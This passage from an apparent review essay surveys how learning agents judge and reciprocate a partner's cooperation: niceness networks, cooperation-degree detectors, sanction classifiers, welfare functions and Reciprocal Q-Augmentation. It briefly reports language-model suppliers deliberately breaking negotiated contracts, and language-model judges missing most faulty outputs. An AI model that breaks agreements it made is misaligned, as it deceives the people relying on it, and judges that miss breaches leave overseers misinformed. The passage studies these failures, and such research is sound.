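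Recent work shows that a search for high-value actions readily finds a critic's errors. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared learned Q functions with the true values and found that nothing constrains the estimates beyond the range of the data. Across several standard data sets, the recorded actions averaged about 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size, while the actions with the highest estimated value were almost always at the limit. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways of adjusting actions to raise a critic's estimate. The method whose actions were furthest from the recorded ones exploited the critic's errors and did not perform well.

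Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics*, measured errors in critics' predictions. They trained pairs of critics on fixed data from a simulated robot task, took 128 situations that the critics had not trained on, and replaced the recorded action with increasingly random ones, in six steps from fully recorded to fully random. They compared the critics' predictions with the average result of 64 rollouts. The overestimates averaged 0.38 of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns in the data. For Value Flows, an earlier method, the average was 0.335.

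Li and colleagues reduced the overestimates to 0.165 by making the training targets more pessimistic where the two critics disagreed, and the trained policy succeeded about as often as before. Making all the targets strongly pessimistic reduced the overestimates further, to 0.105, but the policy's success rate dropped from 49 to 36.5 per cent.

Disagreement between the two critics also rose with their error, with a rank correlation of 0.943 across the six steps. With only six values, this means the two orderings matched except for one neighbouring pair. Disagreement is a good sign that actions are unfamiliar on average, but the result doesn't show that it can identify a single misjudged action, which a judge would need to do.

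These figures do not apply directly to Coins. Actions in robot tasks are continuous motor commands that can be unlike anything in the data. The data for Coins include all four moves and lack only their use in certain positions, such as a step onto the partner's coin.

### The niceness network

Eccles and colleagues built a judge that learns while playing with the partner, so it needs neither a simulator nor a cooperative policy trained in advance. They call the partner the innovator and the reciprocating agent the imitator. The innovator simply learns to maximise its own reward. The imitator has a niceness network, which estimates how the innovator's actions affect the imitator's future reward. The niceness of an action is

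n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where s is the innovator's state and a is its action. Q(s, a) is the reward the imitator can expect after that action, and V(s) is the reward it can expect before the innovator has chosen. As with the Reciprocators, the score measures the effect on the agent itself, compared with the innovator's usual behaviour.

The niceness of a player's conduct so far is a discounted sum:

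N = n(latest action) + γ × n(one step earlier) + γ² × n(two steps earlier) + ...

Eccles and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so an action loses half its weight after about 14 steps. Old defections fade, whereas in approximate Markov tit-for-tat they stay in the running total until a punishment resets it.

This agent has no threshold and no separate punishing policy. In training, the imitator receives an extra reward of

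−(N of the imitator − N of the innovator)²

on top of its reward from the game. The extra reward is highest, at zero, when both players have been equally nice. It falls if the imitator is less nice than the innovator, and equally if it is nicer. The hand-written part of the agent is therefore a goal, to be as nice as the partner, and training has to find behaviour that achieves it.

The imitator calculates its own N by applying the network to its own actions. The network has learned how the innovator's actions affect the imitator, so this assumes that the imitator's actions affect the innovator in the same way. The method works only in symmetric games, where both players have the same actions, observations and payoffs. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in the innovator's view of the board.

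The reversal also introduces extrapolation error. The network trains only on the innovator's play, so if the imitator does something that the innovator very rarely does, the Q estimate for it is uninformative. Eccles and colleagues therefore added an imitation term to the training, which penalises the imitator for actions that would be very unlikely under the innovator's policy. (The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the imitator's policy and its estimate of the innovator's.)

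Lerer and Peysakhovich added rare actions to the training data, while Eccles and colleagues discouraged the imitator from taking them. Fujimoto and colleagues also took the second approach, restricting their learner to actions similar to those in its data. Such restrictions help with the agent's own actions, but they cannot stop a new partner from doing something unfamiliar.

Eccles and colleagues tested the two terms in Cleanup by removing each in turn. With the imitation term alone, the group did no better than selfish agents, so copying the innovator's moves was not enough to produce cooperation. The group sometimes solved the dilemma with only the niceness reward, but the results varied more between training runs than with both terms.

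To see what the network had learned in Coins, Eccles and colleagues played 100 games with the final policies from one training run. Average niceness was −0.35 when the innovator took a coin of the wrong colour, −0.004 when it took one of its own and 0.007 when it took none. The network had learned to single out theft without being given a definition of it. In one of these games, it also gave lower values to steps towards the imitator's coin than to steps away from it. It did so even though the debit for such steps is near zero, because it learns from what the innovator usually does next.

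A score of −0.35 seems small for an action that reduces the imitator's reward by 2 points. This may be because V(s) already includes part of the loss. Suppose the innovator takes the coin with probability p, and taking it lowers the imitator's expected reward by 2 points compared with leaving it. The niceness of the theft is then −2 × (1 − p), which equals −0.35 when p is about 0.83. If the innovator took the coin every time, the niceness would be zero. The network may instead be underestimating the harm, and the averages don't show which explanation is right.

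If the network is accurate, the innovator's niceness averages zero however it behaves, because V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions it might take. A rule with a fixed threshold would therefore fail to punish an innovator that habitually steals. The matching reward avoids this problem by scoring both players against the same standard. If the innovator usually steals, an imitator that leaves the innovator's coins alone scores above zero and loses reward for being too nice, so it has a reason to steal too.

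### Comparison with a hand-coded measure

Eccles and colleagues also trained imitators with a hand-coded measure instead of the niceness network. This separates learning to reciprocate from learning what to reciprocate.

| Game | What the hand-coded measure counts | How the niceness network compared |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Coins of the wrong colour taken | Both did better than selfish agents, but neither reached near-perfect cooperation |
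| Cleanup | Waste removed from the river | Both did far better than selfish agents, and the network came close to the hand-coded measure |
| Harvest | Apples near each apple taken, up to three | Both did better than selfish agents, but the hand-coded measure led to higher rewards with less training |

In Coins, both kinds of imitator cooperated less than approximate Markov tit-for-tat had in its own version of the game. Errors in the niceness network can't be the main reason, since the imitator with the hand-coded measure, which detects every theft, also fell short. Eccles and colleagues think the reason is that an agent switching between two distinct policies gives its partner a clearer response to learn from than an imitator, whose response varies by degree.

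In Harvest, the hand-coded measure is only an approximation, but it did better than the learned one. Groups using either measure first learned to strip the map of apples and then recovered. Eccles and colleagues measured sustainability as the average fraction of the game that had passed when a player ate an apple. A perfectly even pace would give 0.5, and the selfish groups scored 0.1. The groups with the hand-coded measure reached higher sustainability sooner, presumably because their imitators didn't have to learn what good conduct was before responding to it.

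In Cleanup, rewards were similar with the hand-coded measure and the niceness network, but the imitators responded to the innovator much more strongly with the hand-coded measure. Eccles and colleagues trained a further network to predict every player's actions from recorded games, and used the strength of its internal connections to measure one player's influence on another. The innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97 with the hand-coded measure but only 0.35 with the niceness network. Between selfish agents, which have no built-in reason to reciprocate, it was 0.27. The niceness imitators responded more to the innovator than to each other (0.22), but matching the partner's niceness describes their behaviour much less well than it describes that of the imitators with the hand-coded measure.

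## Classifiers that estimate a partner's cooperativeness or intent

An agent can also judge its partner with a classifier, a network trained on recorded examples of behaviour labelled "cooperative" or "defecting". The classifier estimates which kind the partner's behaviour resembles more. It doesn't need a simulator, access to the partner's rewards, or an estimate of what any action is worth. But because it learns about defection only from the examples, it may misjudge a partner that defects in a way they don't contain.

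### The cooperation-degree detector

When moves are labelled as cooperation or defection, a player can estimate a partner's cooperativeness by counting each kind. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) set out to estimate it in games where the agent sees only screen images, not the partner's actions or rewards. They tested their agent in two games.

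Leibo and colleagues measured how often a policy fires its beam in Fruit Gathering, a game where players collect apples. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back 40 frames after a player takes it. Two hits from the beam remove a player for 20 frames, which leaves the apples to the shooter. In Apple-Pear, the board holds one apple and one pear. One player gets 1 point for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, the other gets the reverse, and each step loses a player 0.01 points. A cooperator takes only the fruit it prefers, while a defector takes either fruit whenever it is worth more than the points lost in reaching it. A defector five steps from the fruit it values less gains 0.45 points by taking it, and its partner loses the chance to earn 1 point.

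Wang and colleagues first trained a cooperative and a defecting baseline policy for each player by changing how much the other player's points counted in training. In Fruit Gathering, each point the other player scored counted as half a point for the cooperative policy and as nothing for the defecting one. In Apple-Pear, a single network controlled both players and maximised a weighted sum of their rewards. The weights were equal for cooperation, while for defection they were 0.75 for the defector's own reward and 0.25 for its partner's.

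Training a separate policy for every shade of cooperativeness would have taken too much computation, so they blended the baselines:

π(w) = w × π(cooperative) + (1 − w) × π(defecting)

The number w, called the cooperation degree, runs from 0 to 1. A player with w = 0.7 in effect follows the cooperative policy on a random 70 per cent of its steps and the defecting policy on the rest. When the researchers matched blends against each other, a player with a lower degree earned more for itself, and the pair earned more in total when both degrees were high. The degrees only rank policies, so a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3 but not twice as cooperative.

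The detector is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence of images and keeps a memory of the earlier ones. Its training recordings covered only the two extremes, with the label 1 for a player following its cooperative baseline and 0 for a player following its defecting baseline. For Fruit Gathering, there were 2,000 recordings of each kind at each of four lengths, from 40 to 70 frames.

During a match, the written rule does three things at every step:

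- It feeds recent images to the detector, which returns a reading of the partner's cooperation degree.
- It moves a running estimate towards that reading: new estimate = (1 − f) × old estimate + f × reading.
- It adds a small bonus, the reciprocation level, and plays the blend with the resulting degree.

In Fruit Gathering, the smoothing factor f was 0.02, and the detector used the last 50 images. In Apple-Pear, f was 1, so there was no smoothing. The agent becomes more or less cooperative by degrees as its estimate changes, so the rule has no threshold or countdown.

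Although the detector was trained only on the extremes, its readings for the blends rose almost linearly with w. The line shifted with the agent's own behaviour, since a partner plays differently against a cooperator than against a defector. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a separate line for each of the agent's own blends and used the nearest one to correct the reading. They plot the readings but report no error rates.

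Two copies of the agent reached full cooperation in both games from every starting point, including mutual defection, which the bonus helps them escape. With perfect detection and a bonus of 0.05 (an invented figure), each copy would answer a cooperation degree of 0 with 0.05, then 0.05 with 0.10, and both would reach 1 after 20 updates. Against a partner that always defects, the agent would stay at 0.05 and lose little.

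In another test, the partner switched between its two baselines at regular intervals. The agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the pair earned more in total than if the agent had always defected. Detection became less accurate when the partner switched quickly. In Fruit Gathering, smoothing must cause some of this inaccuracy. With f at 0.02, the estimate takes 35 steps to move halfway to a new reading, and the reading is partly out of date until the old behaviour has left the 50-image window. When the partner switches every 100 steps, the shortest interval tested in this game, the agent spends much of each interval responding to the partner's previous policy.

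### Shortcuts in judging partners

The copies took longer to reach full cooperation in Fruit Gathering than in Apple-Pear. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the detector picks up in each game, and both explanations suggest a weakness.

In Fruit Gathering, according to the paper, the main feature for detection is how often a player fires its beam. A blend follows the defecting policy on a fixed share of its steps, so if the defecting baseline fires often and the cooperative one rarely, the firing rate falls roughly in proportion as w rises. This makes the straight line less impressive, because a program that only counted shots would produce much the same plot.

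A shortcut is a feature that separates the training examples but isn't what makes them cooperative. It fails when the feature doesn't match a partner's conduct. For example, a partner in Fruit Gathering might never fire its beam, but stay close to the agent and take each apple just before the agent gets there, returning to the apples on its own side only when none are left near the agent. The agent loses a point for every apple it would have reached. The pair also collects fewer apples in total, because new apples can't replace those left unpicked. Since the recordings show no beam, the detector would probably rate this partner as highly cooperative, and the agent would respond with nearly full cooperation for the whole game. A judge that counted the agent's own losses would register each stolen apple.

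The shortcut can fail in other ways. A partner that fires into empty space harms nobody but would look like a defector. A defector with good aim can look fairly mild, since two hits in every 22 steps are enough to keep the agent off the board most of the time, while one with poor aim would fire more and do less damage.

In Apple-Pear, cooperators and defectors often behave the same way. A player standing near its preferred fruit takes it under either policy, and the detector tends to classify this as cooperation. Wang and colleagues attribute the copies' quick convergence to this, since each copy was classified as cooperative and received cooperation in return. The mistake is harmless between two copies that are both ready to cooperate, but against a defector the agent may keep cooperating until its partner heads for the wrong fruit, when it may be too late to save that fruit.

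Every partner in these tests was a baseline, a blend of the baselines or another copy of the agent, which itself plays blends. Wang and colleagues did not test the cooperation-degree detector on partners outside this family, such as a hand-written program, a person or a network trained by another method. The niceness network avoids part of this problem because it learns from the partner it is playing, while the detector does not change after training.

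### Intent and outcome

Each recording's label depends on the policy that produced it, not on what happened in it, so a defecting player that happened to do no damage still counted as a defector. The detector therefore estimates what kind of player the partner is, while many other methods use the resulting harm or benefit. The two approaches can give different results when luck affects the outcome.

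Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, used dice to separate intent from outcome. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The selfish die gave the roller all the money on a 1, 2, 3 or 4, an even split on a 5, and the other player all the money on a 6. Of the other two dice, one favoured an even split and the other a generous one. The choice of die showed what the roller wanted, but any die could produce any of the three results. The other player could then raise or lower the roller's payoff by up to $9, at no personal cost.

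Judging only by the result would, one time in three, pass someone who chose the selfish die, and it would condemn some people who chose the fair die and were unlucky. Judging only by the choice of die would avoid both mistakes, but none of the 30 responders did this. Eleven went by the result alone, 14 used both the result and the choice of die, and the other five gave the roller $9 in every case. On average, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one.

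Some of this came from a wish to even out the money. A selfish result lowered the response by $2.17 even when the roller had no choice of die, but the effect was about twice as large when the roller had some control. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing accidents may be useful in repeated dealings because it teaches people to take more care, and that results may be a better guide than apparent intentions when people deceive each other. These reasons would also apply to an artificial agent. *To Punish or to Leave*, a later experiment with two dice, also gave some responders the option of changing partners. The paper predicted that this choice would depend only on intent, which should predict a partner's future conduct better than one roll does.

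Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, contrast their two agents using a game in which a player chooses which die to roll. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat would respond to the choice of die, because its debit depends on an action's expected result. Consequentialist conditional cooperation would respond to the roll, because it adds up its own rewards, cooperates while the total is above a threshold and otherwise follows its selfish policy. It doesn't need to see the partner's actions, so it can be used in games like Fishery, where the players live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other.

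To set the threshold, the agent simulates many games between two cooperators and many between a cooperator and a defector:

threshold = (1 − a) × (a low percentile of the totals with a cooperator) + a × (the average total with a defector)

In an example from Fishery, the researchers used the 10th percentile and set a to 0.05. If a were zero, about one in ten simulated cooperative games would be below the threshold at any given time, so the designer in effect sets the false-alarm rate by choosing the percentile. A higher percentile catches more defectors but also wrongly flags more cooperators. The calculation assumes that a real cooperative partner plays like the simulated one.

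Luck matters more in a risky version of the Pong Player's Dilemma. When one player scores, the other has a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, instead of always losing 2. The average loss is the same. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the two agents in 1,000-step games.

| Strategy | Safety, ordinary Pong | Safety, risky Pong | Incentive to cooperate, ordinary Pong | Incentive to cooperate, risky Pong |
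|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist conditional cooperation | −4.6 | −12.2 | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −5.2 | −3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Always cooperate | −18.4 | −23.6 | −12.3 | −12.8 |

In ordinary Pong, judging by results works as well as judging by expected results and takes much less computation. In risky Pong, judging by results can leave defectors unpunished. The chance that a defector's first seven points cause the agent no loss is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 per cent, and the agent has no reason to punish until it takes a loss. A partner therefore does better by defecting. The agent that uses the debit still protects itself, but it scored −3.6 against a copy of itself, compared with −0.7 for two unconditional cooperators. The rare, large losses make simulated averages noisier, so it was presumably punishing cooperators by mistake.

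The debit in approximate Markov tit-for-tat depends on the expected result of the partner's action, not on what the partner was trying to do, although Peysakhovich and Lerer call the method "intention-based". In the dice game, the roller knows the odds, so the expected result is a good guide to the intention. But a Pong player who means to return the ball gently and mishits it gets the same debit as one who played the same shot on purpose.

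### Learning from other players' punishments

Training a classifier to recognize defection requires a decision about which examples count as defection. Wang and colleagues made that decision through the rewards they used in training. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) leaves it to the other players. In its games, players can zap one another with a beam. The first zap freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second follows soon afterwards, the target loses 10 points and is removed for a while. Whenever one player has another in range, a public record stores what the first player saw and whether it fired. Each agent trains its own classifier on this record to predict from a single image whether a player who saw it would fire.

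The hand-written part of the agent is a reward. An agent gets a bonus for zapping someone if its classifier estimates at least a 50% chance that others would do the same. If the estimate is lower, the agent gets a penalty twice as large as the bonus. Like the imitator agents in Eccles and colleagues' work, it has to learn the rewarded behaviour through training.

Vinitsky and colleagues tried this in two group games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Berries grow faster when more patches share their colour, so the group does best by settling on one, but half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green. Everyone would also rather eat than plant. The other game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, in which apples grow well only if the group focuses on cleaning one kind. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated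 better and earned more reward than groups without it, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped.

The researchers report that the classifier reached high balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on cases where a player fired and cases where it didn't. They show this in a plot but give no error rates. High accuracy is also easier to reach here than it sounds, because agents earn a bonus for zapping the players their classifiers pick out. This moves their behaviour towards the predictions and makes the predictions more accurate.

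The games also make the classifier's task easy by colouring each player according to its recent actions. A player takes on the colour of the berry it last planted or the waste it last cleaned, and may turn grey after eating. Grey players are usually free riders, so the classifier can do well by looking at colour. But a long-time planter can also turn grey after eating a berry, and a free rider can plant one berry and look like a contributor until it eats again. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier depends on such a visible cue and suggest using short video clips instead of single images.

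The labels are also imperfect, because players zap each other to compete for berries and those shots are recorded as disapproval. The classifier's only standard of good conduct is what the group has punished before. If players happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the group can settle on blue even though nobody prefers it, and the classifier would still be accurate about that norm.

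Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier on the record after 50 million steps. When they let it continue learning in the Cleanup game, the group's rewards rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish why, but they offer two possible explanations. Once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may stop classifying it as wrong. Alternatively, players may still be firing at random after most of the group has begun to cooperate, which would teach the classifier to mark cooperators for punishment. Stopping training prevents both problems, but the classifier then cannot learn to recognise new kinds of cheating.

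### Language models as judges of agreements

An explicit agreement between players can define what counts as defection. If the agreement names labelled moves, detecting defection doesn't require a learned judge. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tests language models in one-round games where each player announces a move before choosing one, so a program can list every possible broken promise by comparing announcements with moves.

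Language models can also follow a written punishment strategy when defection is easy to recognise. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents chose between cheap and expensive meals in a group dilemma, and those instructed to punish defectors identified and punished them very reliably. The written instructions may matter a good deal. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), models could see how much each player had paid into a common pot and could pay to punish one another, and players who had contributed more received more punishment. This was not retaliation, since the punishment a model received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12).

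Agreements in ordinary language need interpretation. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), a language model interprets the agreement once, before play begins. A customer and a supplier negotiate a contract for a series of deliveries, and the model translates it into prices, quantities, a payment schedule and any special clauses. Finding a breach then only requires comparing numbers. One player in the tests follows a written rule much like Grim's. It keeps to the contract until it observes the other side break it, then permanently stops dealing with them.

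A manual check of all 159 contracts that the language models negotiated found no translation errors. That suggests an error rate below about 2 per cent for contracts like these, in which the players had to state the main terms explicitly. But an accurate reading of a contract doesn't explain why someone broke it. Ingredients can spoil or fail to arrive, and only the supplier sees this. When both players followed the written rule, the supplier still broke the contract in 2.8 per cent of games, presumably through bad luck, and the customer then ended the relationship.

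The problem is larger when the supplier is a language model. Against the rule-following customer, three models from 2026 broke the contract in 16 to 42 per cent of games. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, done with help from a language model, classed 55.6 per cent of suppliers' breaches as deliberate, compared with 93.6 per cent of customers'. The written rule treats deliberate and accidental breaches the same way. The players can soften this, for example by agreeing on a clause that carries a missed delivery over to the next period, but the models seldom did so unless prompted.

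*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compares translating an agreement once at the start of a game with interpreting it throughout. Two language-model players cross a board of coloured tiles, paying a chip of the matching colour for each tile, and they agree beforehand which tiles to pay for on each other's behalf. In one version, a judge model turns the agreement into a short data file, both players approve it, and a program carries it out. In the other, the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move. If it does, the program transfers the promised chip directly, so there is no need to punish a player for withholding it.

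On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players finished in 79 per cent of games with the data file, 46 per cent with the reinterpreted ordinary-language agreement and 61 per cent with no contract. Wyse and colleagues describe the judge as highly accurate and don't attribute the difference to its mistakes. Both versions of the agreement covered about the same number of tiles, usually slightly too few, but players with the ordinary-language version proposed about half as many additional trades. They cited the agreement in 94 per cent of their refusals to trade, compared with 74 per cent for players with the data file. The form of an agreement can change how players behave even if the judge applies it correctly.

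Language models are less dependable when they have to judge more than whether a stated term was met. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) compares a model's verdicts with those of three human annotators on whether a player's reasoning fitted its assigned character in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. Most disagreements arose because the model judged the action rather than the reasoning. It often passed a player whose reasoning ignored the assigned character, simply because accepting the offer broke no rule. A judge with this bias would be poor at telling a deliberate breach from an accident.

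Overall accuracy can hide a high rate of missed defections. If 95 of every 100 deals are honest, a judge that approves every deal is 95 per cent accurate but catches no cheats. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that carry out transactions, cites work by Jain and colleagues (2025) in which language-model judges correctly rejected fewer than a quarter of faulty outputs. *Catching One in Five* argues for using a judge's measured miss rate to correct its reported results. For example, if a judge catches one breach in four, raises no false alarms and reports 5 breaches in 100 deals, the true number is about 20.

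## Cooperative and punishing policies found by training

After the judge's verdict, the written rule only selects which trained network controls the agent next. An engineer named the two networks "cooperate" and "punish", but each network's behavior depends on the reward formula used in training and on how the training run turned out.

The same formula doesn't always produce the same behaviour. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that agents trained on the pair's combined reward in Coins learned to take only their own coins. But when Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues tried several standard training methods on a version of Coins in *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), none of the agents learned to cooperate, although some of the methods used shared rewards. In Stastny and colleagues' asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, choosing B maximises the combined payoff. They trained agents to maximise that payoff, but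 in some runs the agents learned to choose S, and the researchers discarded those runs.

### Fairness in the cooperative policy

An engineer who trains on the combined reward also chooses a standard of fairness, because the sum does not depend on how the points are divided. Lerer and Peysakhovich think the sum is natural for symmetric games like theirs, but they acknowledge that people also care about distribution. They note that an engineer could train the cooperative policy on another objective and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This would change what counts as cooperation without changing the written rule.

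A formula that scores an outcome by the payoffs of all the players is a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues discuss several, and three of them rank the outcomes of their Bach or Stravinsky game differently:

| Welfare function | Both choose B (4 and 1) | Both choose S (2 and 2) | A shared coin toss decides (3 and 1.5 on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Smaller payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
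| Product of the payoffs | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

All three are impartial, since swapping the two players would not change any score. Impartiality rules out some outcomes. For example, no impartial welfare function would rank payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10. But impartiality doesn't settle the choice between B and S.

In that game, a partner with another standard gains nothing by insisting on it, so the judge doesn't register a defection. In other games the judge does. Suppose two players, A and B, share a tap. An hour's water is worth 4 points to A and 2 to B, and if both use the tap, each gets half the water. The total is highest when A uses the tap every hour and B never does. For both to earn the same amount, A must have the tap for one hour in three and B for the other two.

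When an A trained to maximise the total meets a B trained for equality, both use the tap in the hours that B regards as its own, so A gets 2 points and B gets 1. A treats B's 1 point as gained by cheating, because by A's standard B should have stayed away. B treats A's 2 points the same way. Each agent adds a positive debit to its running total two hours out of three, and soon each punishes the other, although both are cooperating as they were trained to.

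With the standards reversed, neither agent uses the tap for two hours out of three, because A leaves those hours to B while B leaves every hour to A. The pair earns a third of what it could, but neither judge records a defection, because neither agent gains by giving up water.

### Partners with different standards

A similar asymmetry probably explains why the mixed pairs that Stastny and colleagues tested in their variant of Coins scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. Only the player who benefits less from the shared coins has a reason to take extra coins. If that player is trained for equality, it takes them and its partner punishes it. If it is trained for the highest total, it never takes them, so its partner has nothing to punish.

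They also tested agents without a welfare function, trained using Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, a method in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents from separate training runs cooperated when paired. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, different runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Training can therefore produce a standard of fairness that nobody chose.

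As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave the agent a list of acceptable welfare functions and a cooperative policy for each. Before treating an action as defection, the agent checks whether the partner is following another welfare function on the list. If so, it picks again from the list, at random in the simplest version, instead of punishing. In the arrangement that had scored 0.12, giving one of the two agents this flexibility raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent had it.

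A partner can exploit this flexibility by being inflexible. An agent that accepts either standard will end up following the equality standard with a partner that accepts only that one, even if the flexible agent does worse as a result. The method also requires a person to have listed the partner's standard in advance.

Agents can fail to work together even if they share a standard. Eccles and colleagues point out that more than one policy can maximise the total reward in Cleanup. If the best arrangement for five equally able players has two cleaners, there are ten ways to choose them, all with the same total. Training will settle on one of these, or on some way of taking turns. If an engineer then combines five networks that each learned to eat while others cleaned, no apples will grow, even though each network came from a group that cooperated well.

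Shared rewards can also produce players who contribute very little, since a player gets the same reward whoever does the work. Agapiou and colleagues found that agents trained on shared rewards did worse overall across their games than self-interested agents. In their version of Cleanup, however, only the agents with shared rewards did significantly better than agents that moved at random.

### Selfish and harmful punishment

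The punishing policy in approximate Markov tit-for-tat comes from selfish self-play, so nobody trained it to punish. In Coins it takes every coin it can reach, and it hurts the partner only because some of those coins are the partner's. How well such a policy punishes depends on how much the players' interests conflict. In a trading relationship, as Lerer and Peysakhovich note, the equivalent would be to stop dealing with the partner, who would lose only what the trade was worth.

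Stastny and colleagues trained a punishing policy to minimise the partner's reward. In their variant of Coins, an agent can do this by leaving its own coin where it is, so that no new coins appear. If it does this perfectly, both players get nothing, which makes punishing a cooperative partner by mistake especially harmful.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri and colleagues devised Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, a method that trains cooperative and punishing policies without access to the partner's rewards. The agent has a model of its partner, two modified Q functions and a judge.

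The partner model predicts how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. An encoder reads the state and both players' actions at each step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Another part of the network turns this memory into a short list of numbers that summarises how the partner is currently playing. The last part uses the summary, the state and a possible action by the agent to calculate the probability of each response. Training penalises wrong predictions and abrupt changes in the summary from one step to the next.

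The agent uses these predictions in two formulas, one for each policy:

Q(cooperate) = Q(s, a, b) + w × Q(s, b′, a)

Q(punish) = Q(s, a, b) − v × Q(s, b′, a)

Q(s, a, b) is the agent's own expected reward in state s if it plays a and the partner plays b, and b′ is the partner's predicted response to a. The last term of each formula swaps the two actions, so it is the reward the agent would expect if it made the partner's predicted move and the partner made the agent's. The agent uses this as a substitute for the partner's reward. A person sets the weights w and v.

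Morri and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, except that defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5. With both weights set to 1, a single round works out as follows:

| Partner's predicted move | Agent's move | Agent's reward | Substitute for partner's reward | Cooperative score (sum) | Punishing score (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
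| Cooperate | Defect | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the plus sign, cooperating scores higher whatever the partner does, so the cooperative policy keeps cooperating even if the model correctly predicts defection. With the minus sign, defecting always scores higher. The weight v sets how harmful the punishment is. When v is zero, the punishing policy is selfish, and as v rises, hurting the partner counts for more relative to the agent's own reward.

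The substitute works only if the partner wants roughly what the agent would want in its place. Morri and colleagues require the two players to have the same actions and the same ranking of outcomes, though the sizes of the rewards can differ. The asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game breaks this condition. If both players choose B, the player who gets 4 points assumes that its partner also gets 4, so it estimates the total as 8 instead of 5. It correctly estimates the total for S as 4. Its partner estimates 2 for B and 4 for S. Each player would conclude that the outcome it prefers is also best for the pair.

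Another difficulty arises in games where players have positions, because the printed formulas swap the players' actions but not their places on the board. If the agent is in an orchard and the partner is beside a river, the substitute measures what the partner's move would be worth to a player in the orchard. The paper calls it a crude approximation.

The judge compares the partner's move with the moves the agent's own cooperative policy would make:

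loss = average of Q(cooperate) over the moves that policy would make − Q(cooperate) for the partner's actual move

The agent adds the loss to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. The rest of the rule works as in approximate Markov tit-for-tat, except that a person sets the number of punishment steps as well as the threshold.

The substitute for the partner's reward depends on the predicted response, not the actual one, so it cancels out in the subtraction, leaving only the agent's own expected loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defection against a cooperating agent adds 3 to the total, counting only that round. The floor at zero prevents a partner from using earlier generous play to offset later cheating. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has no such floor, so negative debits can offset later thefts.

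The agent uses its own policy as the standard, so it doesn't need to know the partner's policy. But this also holds the partner to the agent's own way of cooperating. That matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one cooperative move, but it matters more in a game where one player should clean while the other eats.

### Results in matrix games and CleanUp-Lite

Morri and colleagues paired their agent with a learner trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method for maximising the learner's own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always used the cooperative policy averaged 0.7 points per round, while the learner averaged 3.7. When the agent could also punish, the two players' combined reward reached 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO learners. The result was the same whether the agent trained its policies beforehand or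 learned them during the match.

In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10 and gains by slightly undercutting the other. The best total is 20. Two PPO learners reached 14 ± 4. The switching agent paired with a PPO learner reached 19.3 ± 1.7 when the agent's policies were trained beforehand, and 16.8 ± 2.9 when it was still learning them.

CleanUp-Lite is a two-player version of Cleanup on a 4-by-5 grid. Apples grow in one column and dirt collects in another. A player can zap its partner, which stops the partner from acting for five rounds. Pairs trained with the QMIX method to maximise their combined reward earned a high total but divided it very unequally. Two copies of the cooperative-only agent earned more in total and divided it almost equally.

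The benefit of switching is much less clear here than in the matrix games. The table gives averages over five training runs, with apples and dirt counted for one PPO learner.

| | Two PPO learners | Cooperative-only agent and PPO learner | Switching agent and PPO learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward | 14 ± 5 | 18 ± 5 | 16 ± 2 |
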